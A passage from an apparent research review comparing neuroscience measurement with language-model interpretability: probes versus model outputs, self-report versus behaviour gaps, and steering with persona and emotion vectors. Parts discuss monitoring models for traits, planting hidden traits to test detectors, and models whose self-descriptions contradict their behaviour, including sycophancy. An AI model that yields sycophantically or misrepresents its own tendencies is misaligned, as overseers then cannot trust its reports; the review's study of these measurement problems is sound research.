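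Unreliable measurement explains little of why these correlations are small. The cognitive tests had a reliability of 0.90 and cortical thickness had a reliability of more than 0.96, so measured correlations between them should be at least √(0.90 × 0.96) ≈ 93% of their true size. Measurements of connections between brain regions were less reliable, at 0.48, but correcting a correlation of 0.16 between a connection and a test with a reliability of 0.90 would raise it only to about 0.24.

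Models that combined many connections did better. Marek and colleagues used them to predict children's scores on tests of acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary. In a separate sample, the predicted and actual scores had a correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to about 15% of the variation. Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023), in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes*, argue that studies of this kind do not always need thousands of people. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024), in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies*, propose better study designs. These approaches may help researchers find reproducible associations, but a correlation of 0.39 does not explain how the brain produces an answer.

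Brain scans cannot easily settle disagreements between behavioural measures either. *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, a follow-up to Frey and colleagues' project, reports that what researchers find in the brain depends on how they measure risk-taking. They must therefore decide what counts as taking a risk before they can look for its neural basis.

### Colour vision

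Long before anyone could measure a colour receptor, scientists had learned how many kinds people have. In a colour-matching experiment, a person looks at a disc with a test light on one half and a mixture of three lights of fixed colours, such as red, green and blue, on the other. She adjusts the brightness of the three lights until the halves look the same. People with normal colour vision can match any test light this way, though they sometimes have to move one of the three lights to the test side. They usually can't make a match with only two lights.

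The matching halves can be physically very different, so the eye must discard most of the information about wavelength. Suppose that it has three types of receptor and that each type responds only according to how much light it absorbs. If *s*ᵢ(λ) is the sensitivity of type *i* to wavelength λ, and *I*(λ) is the amount of light at that wavelength, then

response of type *i* = Σ *s*ᵢ(λ) × *I*(λ)

where the sum runs over all wavelengths. Two lights look identical if they produce the same three responses. To make three responses equal, a person needs three things to adjust, which is what the experiments show.

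Thomas Young proposed three types of receptor in 1802, and James Clerk Maxwell supported the idea with colour-matching experiments in the 1850s. In 1964, two American teams measured the receptors directly by shining light through individual cones, the receptor cells for daylight vision, taken from human and monkey retinas. The cones fell into three types according to the wavelengths they absorbed.

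The matching experiments had determined the number of receptor types from behaviour, but not the exact sensitivity of each. If sensitivities *s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ fit a person's matches, then *s*₁ + *s*₂, *s*₂ and *s*₃ fit them equally well, because lights that produce equal responses in the first set also do so in the second. This is a simple case of the problem Anderson raised about mental images, and physiology resolved it much as he had allowed it might. Studies of colour-blind people, many of whom lack one type of cone, had already narrowed the possibilities. In 1987 Baylor, Nunn and Schnapf published recordings of the electrical currents in single macaque cones. The sensitivities they measured closely predicted human colour matches, after correction for the light that the human eye absorbs before it reaches the cones.

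### Motion perception

William Newsome and his colleagues linked neurons to decisions in monkeys during the late 1980s and early 1990s. They trained monkeys to watch a patch of moving dots and report the direction of motion by looking towards one of two targets. Some of the dots moved together in one direction, while the rest moved at random. The experimenters made the task harder by reducing the share that moved together.

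They concentrated on the middle temporal area of the brain, or MT, where each neuron fires most when something moves in its preferred direction. While a monkey did the task, they recorded from one neuron at a time and fitted the position, speed and direction of the dots to that neuron. Then they asked how well an ideal observer could judge the direction from the neuron's firing alone:

neuron's accuracy = probability that it fires more for its preferred direction than for the opposite one

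They calculated this for each share of dots moving together and plotted it alongside the monkey's accuracy on the same trials. The two curves were often very close, so a single neuron could be about as sensitive to motion as the monkey itself.

A neuron might match the monkey's performance without contributing to it, so the group tested for a contribution. On trials with the same weak or absent motion, the monkey's choice varied, and a typical neuron fired slightly more when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. An observer who knew only the firing could guess the choice about 55% of the time. One would expect such a weak relationship if the monkey pooled many neurons. In earlier work, Newsome and Paré had damaged MT chemically and found that monkeys then needed much stronger motion to judge its direction but could still detect contrast about as well as before.

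The most persuasive evidence came from stimulation. Neurons with similar preferred directions lie close together in MT, so Salzman, Britten and Newsome could pass a tiny current through a cluster that preferred, for example, upward motion. At many sites the monkey then reported upward motion more often, as if the experimenters had added upward-moving dots. Interpretability researchers attempt something similar when they steer a language model, but the neuroscientists could express the current's effect in the same units as the stimulus.

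Without such interventions, a good correlation can be misleading. Neurons in another region, the lateral intraparietal area, also change their firing as a monkey decides which way the dots are moving, and their activity often predicts the choice better than MT activity does. In 2016 Katz and colleagues temporarily silenced each area. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at the task, but silencing the lateral intraparietal area barely affected their decisions.

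### Why perception succeeded where self-control failed

Colour and motion researchers could say exactly how their internal measurements should relate to behaviour. For example, if two lights produce equal responses in the cones, a person should be unable to tell them apart, and one clear exception would count against the theory. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a slowdown of 80 milliseconds in the Stroop task should relate to answering "often" when asked about resisting temptation. Researchers who find a correlation of 0.06 between such measures therefore cannot tell whether it is lower than they should expect.

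Perception researchers also varied the stimulus over thousands of trials with the same person or animal, so they could average out much of the noise and study how changes inside the individual related to changes in behaviour. The self-control studies mostly compared one score per person across many people, and unreliable measures damage this kind of comparison most. Marek and colleagues note that scientists have used small samples to find and replicate many links between brain and behaviour when studying changes within a person, or the effects of lesions and treatments. Their call for thousands of participants applies to research on natural differences between people.

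Better methods may still not bring measures of self-control into agreement. Direction of motion is a physical property that an experimenter can set, and the brain has an area with neurons tuned to it. "Self-control" is an everyday word for many ways of resisting temptation, and there may be no single mechanism behind them for a brain scan to find. If Eisenberg and colleagues are right that self-control is not a coherent construct, more reliable instruments will only measure its separate parts more accurately.

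But differences between people can be explained. Men with normal colour vision disagree slightly about how much red they must add to green to match a yellow light. In 1992 Winderickx and colleagues traced part of this disagreement to a common variation in the gene for the red-sensitive pigment, which changes the wavelengths that the pigment absorbs. They already knew from the theory of colour matching which pigment to examine and how a change in it should alter the match, so they did not need thousands of participants or a search through millions of correlations.

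## Experiments that compare a language model's words and actions with its activations

Researchers who want to check a probe against a model's behaviour must first decide which behaviour to use. A model can describe itself, answer a test question or carry out a task, and the results often conflict.

### When behavioural measures disagree

People's self-reports barely predict how they perform on tasks, and several teams have found a similar gap in language models. But these teams used questionnaires designed for people, which may measure the wrong traits. Contreras (2026) tested this explanation in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* by writing 300 new items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times. The answers formed five clusters: responsiveness,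 deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. A model's scores hardly changed from one repetition to the next.

Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to everyday prompts. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the AI judges agreed fairly well about how the models differed, with an average correlation of 0.51. The models' self-reports had a correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings (95% interval −0.07 to 0.18).

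The human ratings of guardedness had a reliability of 0.62, so a perfect self-report could have correlated with them at up to √0.62 ≈ 0.79. The observed correlation was −0.14, which is too low for noise in the ratings to explain. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Self-reports did best on verbosity, with a correlation of 0.40, though the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. They also barely predicted how many words a model wrote.

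Contreras also compared two kinds of questionnaire item, direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendencies, and found that they ranked the models in unrelated orders (average correlation −0.07). For responsiveness, self-reports correlated at 0.53 with the AI judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with the human ratings. An evaluator who checked this questionnaire against AI judges alone would probably think it worked. The self-reports and the AI judges' ratings may share a method effect of the kind that a multitrait-multimethod matrix can reveal, but the evidence is one uncorrected test on 25 models (*p* = 0.04).

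Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested whether a model's behaviour changes along with its self-reports. They gave 11 models questionnaires about specific intentions, such as how carefully the model meant to play a particular card game, and then observed the relevant behaviour. They repeated this about 54 times per model and task, varying the randomness of the output, the standing instructions and the policy described in the questionnaire. In half of the experiment, the model completed the questionnaire and the task in one conversation. In the other half, it began the task in a new conversation and could not see its earlier answers.

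| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Self-report in one setting and the other | Behaviour in one setting and the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy (yielding to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
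| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the correlation disappeared when the model could no longer see its self-report. The last two columns show that the self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings, but behaviour in one setting did not predict behaviour in the other. In Qwen 235B, behaviour in the two settings had a correlation of −0.96, so the model tended to yield least without the questionnaire in view in the same conditions where it yielded most with it. The models were apparently acting on what they had just written, so a questionnaire left in the conversation changes the behaviour it is supposed to predict.

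For implicit bias, the relationship between intention and behaviour was stable but in the wrong direction. When models expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes, their word associations were more stereotyped. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation between intention and behaviour across separate conversations. Kocielnik and colleagues also tried a questionnaire on the "Big Five", the broad personality traits that psychologists most often measure. Only three of its 88 correlations with behaviour were statistically significant, and two of those had the opposite sign from what psychologists would predict.

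Repeating a questionnaire does not solve the problem. In *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models seven questionnaires, each five times in Chinese and five times in English. The profiles were stable enough to identify the model that produced them, but they changed with the language, and the models gave no valid answer to 13% of the items.

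A researcher learns little from finding that a probe disagrees with a model's self-description, because the model's behaviour may contradict that description too. Questions with known correct answers allow a better comparison, and most studies that measure both behaviour and activations use them.

### A verdict lost at the last step

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, to answer YES or NO to whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it was right half the time. But a probe on its activations distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures absent from the probe's training set.

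Researchers often take such a result to mean that a model knows more than it says. Villuri and colleagues also checked the scores from which the model picks its next word, and took the difference between two of them:

*m* = score for YES − score for NO

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever *m* is above zero. Valid conclusions usually had a higher *m* than invalid ones, and *m* had an AUROC of 0.887 when used directly as a measure of validity, with no training. But *m* was positive in all 1,200 cases, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would answer YES every time, even when the conclusion was invalid.

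Villuri and colleagues then changed the threshold, answering YES only when *m* exceeded about 2.93, a value they had fitted on other argument structures. Accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. The average of *m* fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, *m* still ranked the conclusions in largely the same order, and the model answered about 81% of the questions correctly.

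Larger models in the same family needed less help.

| | 0.6 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, free reply | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Correct answers, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of *m* | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The largest model scored lower than the middle one when it could reply freely because 113 of its 1,200 replies contained neither YES nor NO. If an evaluator had seen only the probe score and the 84.8% score for free replies, the model would have seemed to be hiding part of what it knew.

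So most of the apparently hidden knowledge was available in the model's output scores. An outsider could have found it without seeing the activations, if the developer disclosed those scores. Here a behavioural measurement narrowed a claim about a model's internals, as one would expect in a linked division of labour.

The probe still did better than *m*, by 0.076 in the smallest model and 0.008 in the largest. Some of this advantage may come from how plausible the conclusions sound rather than from logic. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still reached 0.817, because an edited conclusion often sounds less plausible even by itself. A probe trained to separate valid from invalid conclusions will use plausibility if it helps, though a model judging validity should ignore it.

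A second task removed this clue. The model read a list of moves, such as three units left and two up, and judged a statement about where an ant following them would finish. Every false position was the correct answer to some other problem, so the position alone did not show whether the statement was true. On short paths, the smallest model's *m* reached only 0.587, while the probe reached 0.704. The probe must have used information about how the position related to the moves, and much of that information was missing from the output scores. On longer paths both measures were close to guessing, at 0.538 and 0.581, presumably because the model could not follow the route. The short-path results are the study's best evidence of a difference between a model's activations and its outputs, but they come from a very small model performing an artificial task.

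### Unequal chances for the probe and the model

A model that uses tools has to work out what a request requires. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) divided this into three yes-or-no questions: whether the answer depends on outside information, whether the information needs processing, and whether the request would change something in the world. The answers sort requests into eight classes. Asking for a footballer's current club requires only outside information, while asking for this month's largest utility bill to be found and paid requires all three.

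The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on 920 requests. Probes that read the activations just before the reply got all three questions right for 92.5% to 94.8% of the requests. When the researchers gave the models the definitions and four examples and asked them to classify the same requests in words, the models got all three right for only 54.4% to 69.5%.

Much of the information was in the wording of the requests. Simple classifiers that saw only the text, without any of the four models, scored 83% to 86%. We can put these figures into Garg's formula, with the best text classifier as the floor and, as a rough assumption, perfect accuracy as the ceiling. The share recovered by the Llama probe is

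(94.0 − 86.0) / (100 − 86.0) ≈ 0.57

so it correctly classified a little over half of what the wording had left unexplained. Choo and colleagues also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentioned a report called "Current Stock" that listed 44 cables, and asked how many cables it listed. The title suggests checking live stock, but the answer is in the question. The probes' accuracy fell to between 58% and 62%, and the text classifiers' to between 36% and 39%. The activations therefore contained some information beyond these surface cues, but the probes had also relied on the cues.

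The probe also had the advantage of learning the researchers' categories from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model saw four. Some of the rules are conventions that would be hard to guess. For example, "Find a hotel" counts as changing nothing, even if the user intends to book. For Llama, the gap between the probe and the model's stated answer was 18.5 percentage points for outside information, 8.5 for processing and 1.2 for changing the world. If the model generally had trouble putting its internal information into words, we might expect a substantial gap for all three. The uneven gaps suggest that some definitions were harder to apply from four examples, although Choo and colleagues did not test this.

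They also did not test whether the models use the information when they choose a tool. A model that misclassifies a request in words might still look up the footballer's club when it has a search engine. Its actions would then agree with the probe, and only its description would be wrong.

Differences in the available clues matter even more in a study of analogies. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models of the Llama 3 family two ranking tasks. The narrative task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. The rhetorical task was to find phrases in Augustine's Latin sermons with parallel constructions, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". They scored each ranking by average precision. To calculate it, one notes at each correct item what share of the items so far are correct, then averages these shares.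 If the only two correct items come first and fourth, the score is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

On the rhetorical task, probes on Llama's activations scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when asked to rate the phrases. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes rhetorical structure but cannot use it when prompted. They also report that parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, and that a ranking based on distance alone scored 0.98. The activations could easily carry information about position, because they came from running the whole sermon through the model. In the prompted version, the researchers shuffled the phrases to remove this information. Because the two tests differed in this way, the gap between the scores is weak evidence about how well Llama can handle rhetorical structure. A better comparison would use correct and incorrect phrases at equal distances.

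On the narrative task, probes and prompts agreed, at about 0.35, but possibly only because both methods failed to find anything. When prompted, the smallest Llama model placed a correct story above an incorrect one only 49% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.82 when prompted, so the stories contained enough information for a much higher score.

### A perfect probe for the wrong property

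A probe can reach 100% accuracy and still be useless for measuring what it is meant to measure. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) set out to show how this happens in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They collected 750 problems, 250 for each of three kinds of reasoning. The deductive problems, where the conclusion must follow from the premises, came from LogiQA 2.0. The inductive problems, which require generalising from observed patterns, were science questions from ARC-Challenge. The abductive problems, which require finding the best explanation, came from αNLI.

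Qwen3-14B answered 86% of the problems correctly. A probe at layer 32 of 40 identified the kind of reasoning perfectly. The activations for the three kinds formed separate clusters with different geometric properties, and a researcher could easily have concluded that the model has three modes of reasoning.

But each kind of reasoning came from a different collection, so the labels for a second probe, trained to identify the collection, matched the first probe's exactly, and it was also 100% accurate. The LogiQA problems have a passage and four options, while the αNLI problems have two observations and two options. The probe remained almost perfect even when Sahoo and colleagues kept only the two collections with four options, since the problems still differed in vocabulary and subject.

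Next, they tried to remove the format from the activations. They predicted each activation vector from the collection it came from, the number of options and the length of the model's reply, and subtracted the prediction:

residual = activation − activation predicted from format

A probe trained on the residuals was right about 33.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that format explains the whole separation.

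This claim is stronger than their control supports. Suppose that one number in the activations averages 5 for deductive problems, 2 for inductive ones and −1 for abductive ones. Since the collection is one of the predictors, the predicted value for each problem will be close to its group's average. Subtracting it brings all three averages to about 0, whether format or reasoning caused the original difference. A linear probe of this kind learns from differences between averages, so its accuracy will fall to about chance. The calculation therefore made the fall from 100% to 33.5% almost inevitable, even if Qwen really had three modes of reasoning. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may remove genuine signal, and leave a milder version to future work.

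They also compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three kinds. The intended kind was the best match 42.5% of the time, which they took as a sign that the model uses much the same strategy throughout. But with 750 problems, the figure would rarely be more than three or four points above the 33.3% expected by chance, so the reasoning probably did vary a little with the type of problem or its format. Their small steering test was inconclusive.

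The experiment still shows that a probe can score highly without giving any evidence about reasoning. It does not establish whether Qwen has distinct modes of reasoning. To settle this, researchers would need problems of all three kinds with the same layout, vocabulary and number of options. They could also train a probe on one deductive and one inductive collection, then test it on a different pair. The probe should still work if it detects deduction, but it would fail if it had only learned to recognise LogiQA.

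### Comparing many models at once

The experiments described so far compare a probe with the same model's answers. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (Hsu, Chou and Chen, 2026) examines whether internal differences between models correspond to differences in their behaviour. It covers 14 versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Seven were base models, trained only to predict text, and seven were instruct models, trained further to follow instructions.

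To measure behaviour, the researchers used the answers of 272 Taiwanese students to seven questionnaires. They showed a model one student's answers to one questionnaire and asked it to complete the others as that student would. They then calculated how strongly 16 traits correlated in the model's answers and compared this with the students' own answers. For example, if two traits correlate at 0.4 among the students and at 0.6 in the model's answers, the model has exaggerated the correlation by a factor of 1.5. Small models tended to understate the correlations overall, and large ones tended to exaggerate them.

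Hsu and colleagues found a direction in each model's activations for each trait by comparing prompts that described people with very high and very low scores on that trait. They then tested whether traits that go together in people also have similar directions. The match with the students' correlations was 0.66 for the largest Qwen instruct model, 0.42 for the next largest and 0.37 for the largest Llama instruct model. It was close to zero for the small models, and no base model exceeded 0.14.

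Across the 14 models, this internal match correlated with the degree of exaggeration at *r* = 0.68. By resampling the models, Hsu and colleagues obtained a 95% interval from 0.19 to 0.87, which allows for anything from a weak relationship to a very strong one. For the instruct models alone the correlation was 0.90, and for the base models it was 0.17. These figures look very different, but each rests on seven models. The standard way to see how uncertain they are is to transform *r* into

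*z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)], with a standard error of 1/√(*n* − 3)

For *n* = 7 the standard error is 0.5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from about 0.46 to 0.98 for the instruct models and from about −0.67 to 0.82 for the base models. The interval for the base models is compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. A formal comparison of the two groups gave *p* = 0.064.

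Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the formula treats the models as independent. The 14 versions come from two families, and members of a family share much of their design and training. Only the three largest instruct models had a clear internal match, and they also exaggerated the most among the nine models whose figures Hsu and colleagues tabulate. The correlation may largely reflect the difference between these three and the rest. Adjusting for size hardly changed the correlation, but the researchers did not adjust for the combination of large size and instruction training, which could have produced both the internal match and the exaggeration.

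The 14-billion-weight Qwen base model exaggerated by a factor of 1.28 with an internal match of only 0.13, so the two measures can also diverge. Hsu and colleagues say they have not shown that the directions cause the answers. Their result justifies little more than repeating the comparison with dozens of unrelated models.

### Four causes of disagreement

When a probe and a model's answers disagree, there are at least four possible explanations, and each has a test that can distinguish it from the others.

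| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty probe | Give a simple classifier only the visible text, and try the probe on examples where the suspected clue is missing or misleading | The simple classifier does as well, or the probe fails |
| Faulty behavioural test | Examine the output scores, reword the question, and force a choice | The gap closes without access to activations |
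| Information present but unused | Remove or change the information inside the network | Neither the model's statements nor its actions change |
| Real difference between what is represented and what is said | Make the same change, recording both statements and actions | Actions depend on the information, but the model's statements contradict it however fairly one asks |

It makes sense to first compare a probe with a classifier that reads only the text, since the classifier takes little compute. When the model writes a long answer, the classifier should see the answer as well as the question. Villuri and colleagues asked models to write out conclusions and then tried to predict which were correct. For the 4-billion-weight model, ten simple features of the written answer, including its length and completeness, gave an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe on the activations. Many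 incorrect answers were fragments, which are easy to recognise from the text. Training a probe can also create a false result. Hsu and colleagues used probes to estimate how strongly traits were correlated inside the models, and found the correlations more exaggerated there than in the models' answers. The same procedure also exaggerated correlations in artificial data with a known structure.

A faulty behavioural test can make a model seem ignorant, or even seem to believe the opposite of the truth. In one version of the logic task, Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if the conclusion followed and "A" if it did not. With one ordering of the options, the 4-billion-weight model's output scores had an AUROC of 0.03, meaning they ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. The same model had judged 93% of them correctly when it could answer YES or NO. Changing the wording corrected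 the reversed ranking, which moving the threshold could not have done.

Worked examples in the new prompt might teach the model the task instead of revealing what it already knew, so researchers should check, as Villuri and colleagues did, that the examples leave the ranking of the output scores largely intact. When the team let the smallest model reason at length before answering, its accuracy rose to 90%, higher than any threshold could achieve with the original scores, so the model had probably computed something new while reasoning.

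If the gap remains after these checks, the researcher still has to find out whether the model uses the information. In the logic task, the 4-billion-weight model gave 82 wrong answers, and a probe trained on other argument structures identified the correct verdict in 63% of them. The probe score alone doesn't show whether the model did not use this information or used it for something other than its answer.

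The tool requests of Choo and colleagues would be good for telling these two possibilities apart. Researchers could give a model a search engine and record what it says a request requires and whether it searches. They could then suppress the direction that the probe uses for "needs outside information". If the model searches as often as before and says the same things, it was probably not using that direction, although another part of the network might have taken over. If it searches less, the information was guiding its actions. If the model had also denied needing outside information, under several wordings and with a fair explanation of the categories, what it represents would really differ from what it says.

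None of the comparisons described here has established such a case. The short paths in the ant task come closest, because Villuri and colleagues removed the obvious clue and checked the output scores. However, they did not change the activations to test whether the model used what the probe found.

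## Experiments that change internal states or plant a known trait

Suppose a model's replies are angrier whenever a certain pattern is strong in its activations. The pattern may cause the anger, or an insulting prompt could cause both, in which case the pattern might not influence the replies. Researchers can tell these cases apart by keeping the prompt the same and changing only the activations.

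Some researchers test methods for finding hidden traits by training a trait into a model and asking other people, or another AI system, to discover it. They know which trait they planted, so they can mark the answer right or wrong, which psychologists cannot do with an anxiety questionnaire. Experiments that only change a model's internal states do not provide this test, because nobody has a list of an ordinary model's traits.

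### Directions for character and emotion

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and their collaborators introduced persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that go with character traits. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models with human judgements, explains how to find one. The researcher writes a description of the trait, such as flattery, and an automated procedure uses it to produce two groups of activations. The persona vector is the difference between their averages:

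*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

Researchers can monitor a model by measuring how far its current activations lie along *v*. They can also control it by adding a multiple of *v* to strengthen the trait, or subtracting one to suppress a trait that the model picked up by accident in later training. A persona vector therefore comes with the linking hypothesis that a high reading along *v* should predict flattery in the text and that adding *v* should produce more of it.

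The textbook also describes a project that extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each Big Five trait, and added them together to mix traits. Kocielnik and colleagues found that Big Five questionnaires barely predict how models behave. An "agreeableness" vector might predict behaviour better, but it might also measure a different trait under the same name. To find out, researchers would have to compare the vector, the questionnaire and the model's behaviour in the same experiment.

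In 2026, Anthropic researchers used stories to find directions for emotions. They released neither their code nor their stories, so *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reconstructed both to look for the same arrangement of emotions in Gemma, an open model. Gemma's directions also responded to ordinary text in ways that fitted this arrangement. But the replication left out the original study's causal tests, so it gives no evidence that these directions affect what Gemma writes. The choice of stories also matters, because invented stories tend to express emotions in obvious, stereotyped ways, and another team found that the strength of the axis from calm to excited depended on the texts.

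*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that steered models along emotion directions. Pushing the activations towards joy or anger changed the tone of the output as intended, according to all three raters, who judged the texts blind. The joyful texts remained fluent, but the angry ones became garbled profanity. Moving the activations towards neutral first produced better-formed words, but the raters did not find the text more coherent. The paper concludes that the direction is actively involved in how the model generates emotion. The anger results support this less well than the joy results, because a push that destroys the model's grammar may work quite differently from the process that produces a fluent angry letter.

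The effect also appears in small models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering moved all nine models tested, with between 124 million and 3 billion weights, in the expected direction. At similar steering strengths, the measured change ranged from 17 for calm in one version of Llama-3.2 to 7,591 for happiness in one version of Gemma-3. These figures measure changes in the activation for the target emotion, so they do not mean that Gemma's text became hundreds of times happier than Llama's. Much of the difference between models comes from how unevenly their activations are spread across directions. Steering researchers could look for a common unit, as Newsome's group had in its moving dots. For example, they could find how strongly worded a prompt must be to change the text as much as a given amount of steering does.

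### What successful steering leaves open

A researcher may change a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, even if the model rarely or never uses that direction for that behaviour. The change therefore doesn't show how the model normally produces the behaviour, just as moving a car by pushing it doesn't show that cars normally move that way.

One reason is that the push can create activations that no ordinary prompt would produce. The activations for related inputs often lie close to a curved surface, or manifold, within the much larger space of possible activations. Suppose that a network arranges the months in a circle, with January at (1, 0) and July at (−1, 0). If a researcher moves January halfway to July in a straight line, the result is (0, 0), the centre of the circle, where there is no month. Moving along the circle would pass through April or October. In symbols,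 with *t* running from 0 to 1,

straight steering: *h* = (1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *t* *h*₁

manifold steering: *h* = *s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *t* *u*₁)

where *u* is a position measured along the curve and *s* converts it back into activations.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares straight steering with steering along the manifold, using a model that predicts numbers from bell-shaped distributions with averages between 300 and 700. Straight steering produced predictions that did not fit any distribution of the intended width, while steering along the manifold kept them much closer to the target. *Why Steering Works* (2026) gives a simple model of the damage, in which a factor between 0 and 1 shrinks as the push grows, and the network's abilities decline with it. The decline is faster when the direction cuts across the manifold than when it runs roughly parallel to it. This would explain why steering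 along an emotion direction can work well one way and ruin the text the other way, although the paper assumes this relationship and does not derive it from a particular manifold.

*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) also runs the test in reverse. The researchers start with a series of desired outputs, search for activations that would produce them, and check whether these activations follow the curve that ordinary inputs produce. They find that representation and behaviour share a geometry. This linking hypothesis is demanding because it requires predicting activations from behaviour as well as behaviour from activations. So far it covers four tasks, and for a trait like honesty there may be no curve that researchers can specify in advance.

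A steering vector can also be an average of things that don't belong together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) examines vectors that researchers obtain by subtracting activations in many pairs of examples and averaging the differences. Steering works better when the individual differences point in much the same direction as their average. The measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If 100 differences of equal length are all at right angles to each other, each has a cosine with the average of only

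1/√100 = 0.1

Researchers can still calculate a vector from such data and name it after a trait, but the vector describes almost none of the examples. Steering also works better when the two groups of examples are well separated along the vector. Both checks use only the activations, so researchers can predict from internal measurements where steering's effect on behaviour will be unreliable.

Adding a direction to a model's activations, even when they stay natural, shows only that the direction can influence behaviour. To find out whether the model normally relies on it, researchers must suppress the direction when the behaviour occurs without intervention. If a model relies on an anger direction, adding it should make a calm reply angrier, and suppressing it should make the reply to an insulting prompt calmer. In the experiments on monkeys, silencing one brain area showed that it contributed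 little to the animal's choice, even though its activity predicted that choice.

### Readable before causal

A direction's influence may also depend on how far training has progressed. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) examined six models from the Pythia suite, with between 160 million and 12 billion weights. Xun used eight copies of each model, saved at points from step 1,000 to step 143,000 of training, and four kinds of task with a designated correct answer.

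At each stage Xun trained a probe to read the relevant variable from the activations and scored it by AUROC. The output received its own score, based on the margin

*s* = score of the correct answer − highest score of any other answer

Then Xun added the probe's direction to the activations, measured the average change in *s*, and compared it with the change from adding random vectors of the same size.

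The probes scored at least 0.990 in every model by step 1,000. The larger models' outputs took much longer to catch up.

| Model | Probe AUROC from step 1,000 | Output AUROC, first to last copy | Growth in the activations along the probe's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 billion weights | at least 0.990 | 0.534 to 0.968 | 47 times |
| 6.9 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.569 to 0.896 | 38 times |
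| 12 billion | at least 0.990 | 0.524 to 0.909 | 57 times |

Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage. In four others, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering towards the correct answer made answers worse. It helped only once, in the largest model at step 8,000, and the effect was gone by step 16,000. With 48 tests at this threshold, we would expect about two false positives, so the single success is weak evidence that steering works, as Xun agrees.

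The representations in this experiment hardly became causal at all, although the title describes them as becoming readable before they become causal. The clearest finding is that the information was readable long before the model's output reflected it. Xun had registered two predictions about when the representations would begin to control the answers, and the results for both were indeterminate. A replication on two sizes of another model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, but they counted as "weak" under rules fixed in advance.

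Xun makes the stronger claim that the output increasingly ignores the variable. The evidence is the effect of a push divided by the typical size of the activations along the same direction. In the largest model, that size grew from 0.038 to 2.16. This growth would have cut the ratio 57-fold even if the effect of the push had stayed the same, so a small ratio does not show that the model uses the information less. The effects were also tiny. The ratio of 0.108% at the end of training means that the push changed *s* by about 0.002 (0.00108 × 2.16), while random pushes in this model typically changed it by about 0.03. In response to the concern that the pushes were too weak, Xun reports that the effect stayed flat at every strength tested.

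A good direction for reading can be a bad one for steering for a purely mathematical reason. Suppose that only two numbers in the activations matter. The first averages 1 when the answer is yes and 0 when it is no. The second averages 0 in both cases, but the two numbers drift up and down together, with equal spread and a correlation of 0.9. The difference between the averages is (1, 0). The best linear probe uses the second number to cancel the drift in the first, so its weights are

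*w* ∝ Σ⁻¹(1, 0) ∝ (1, −0.9)

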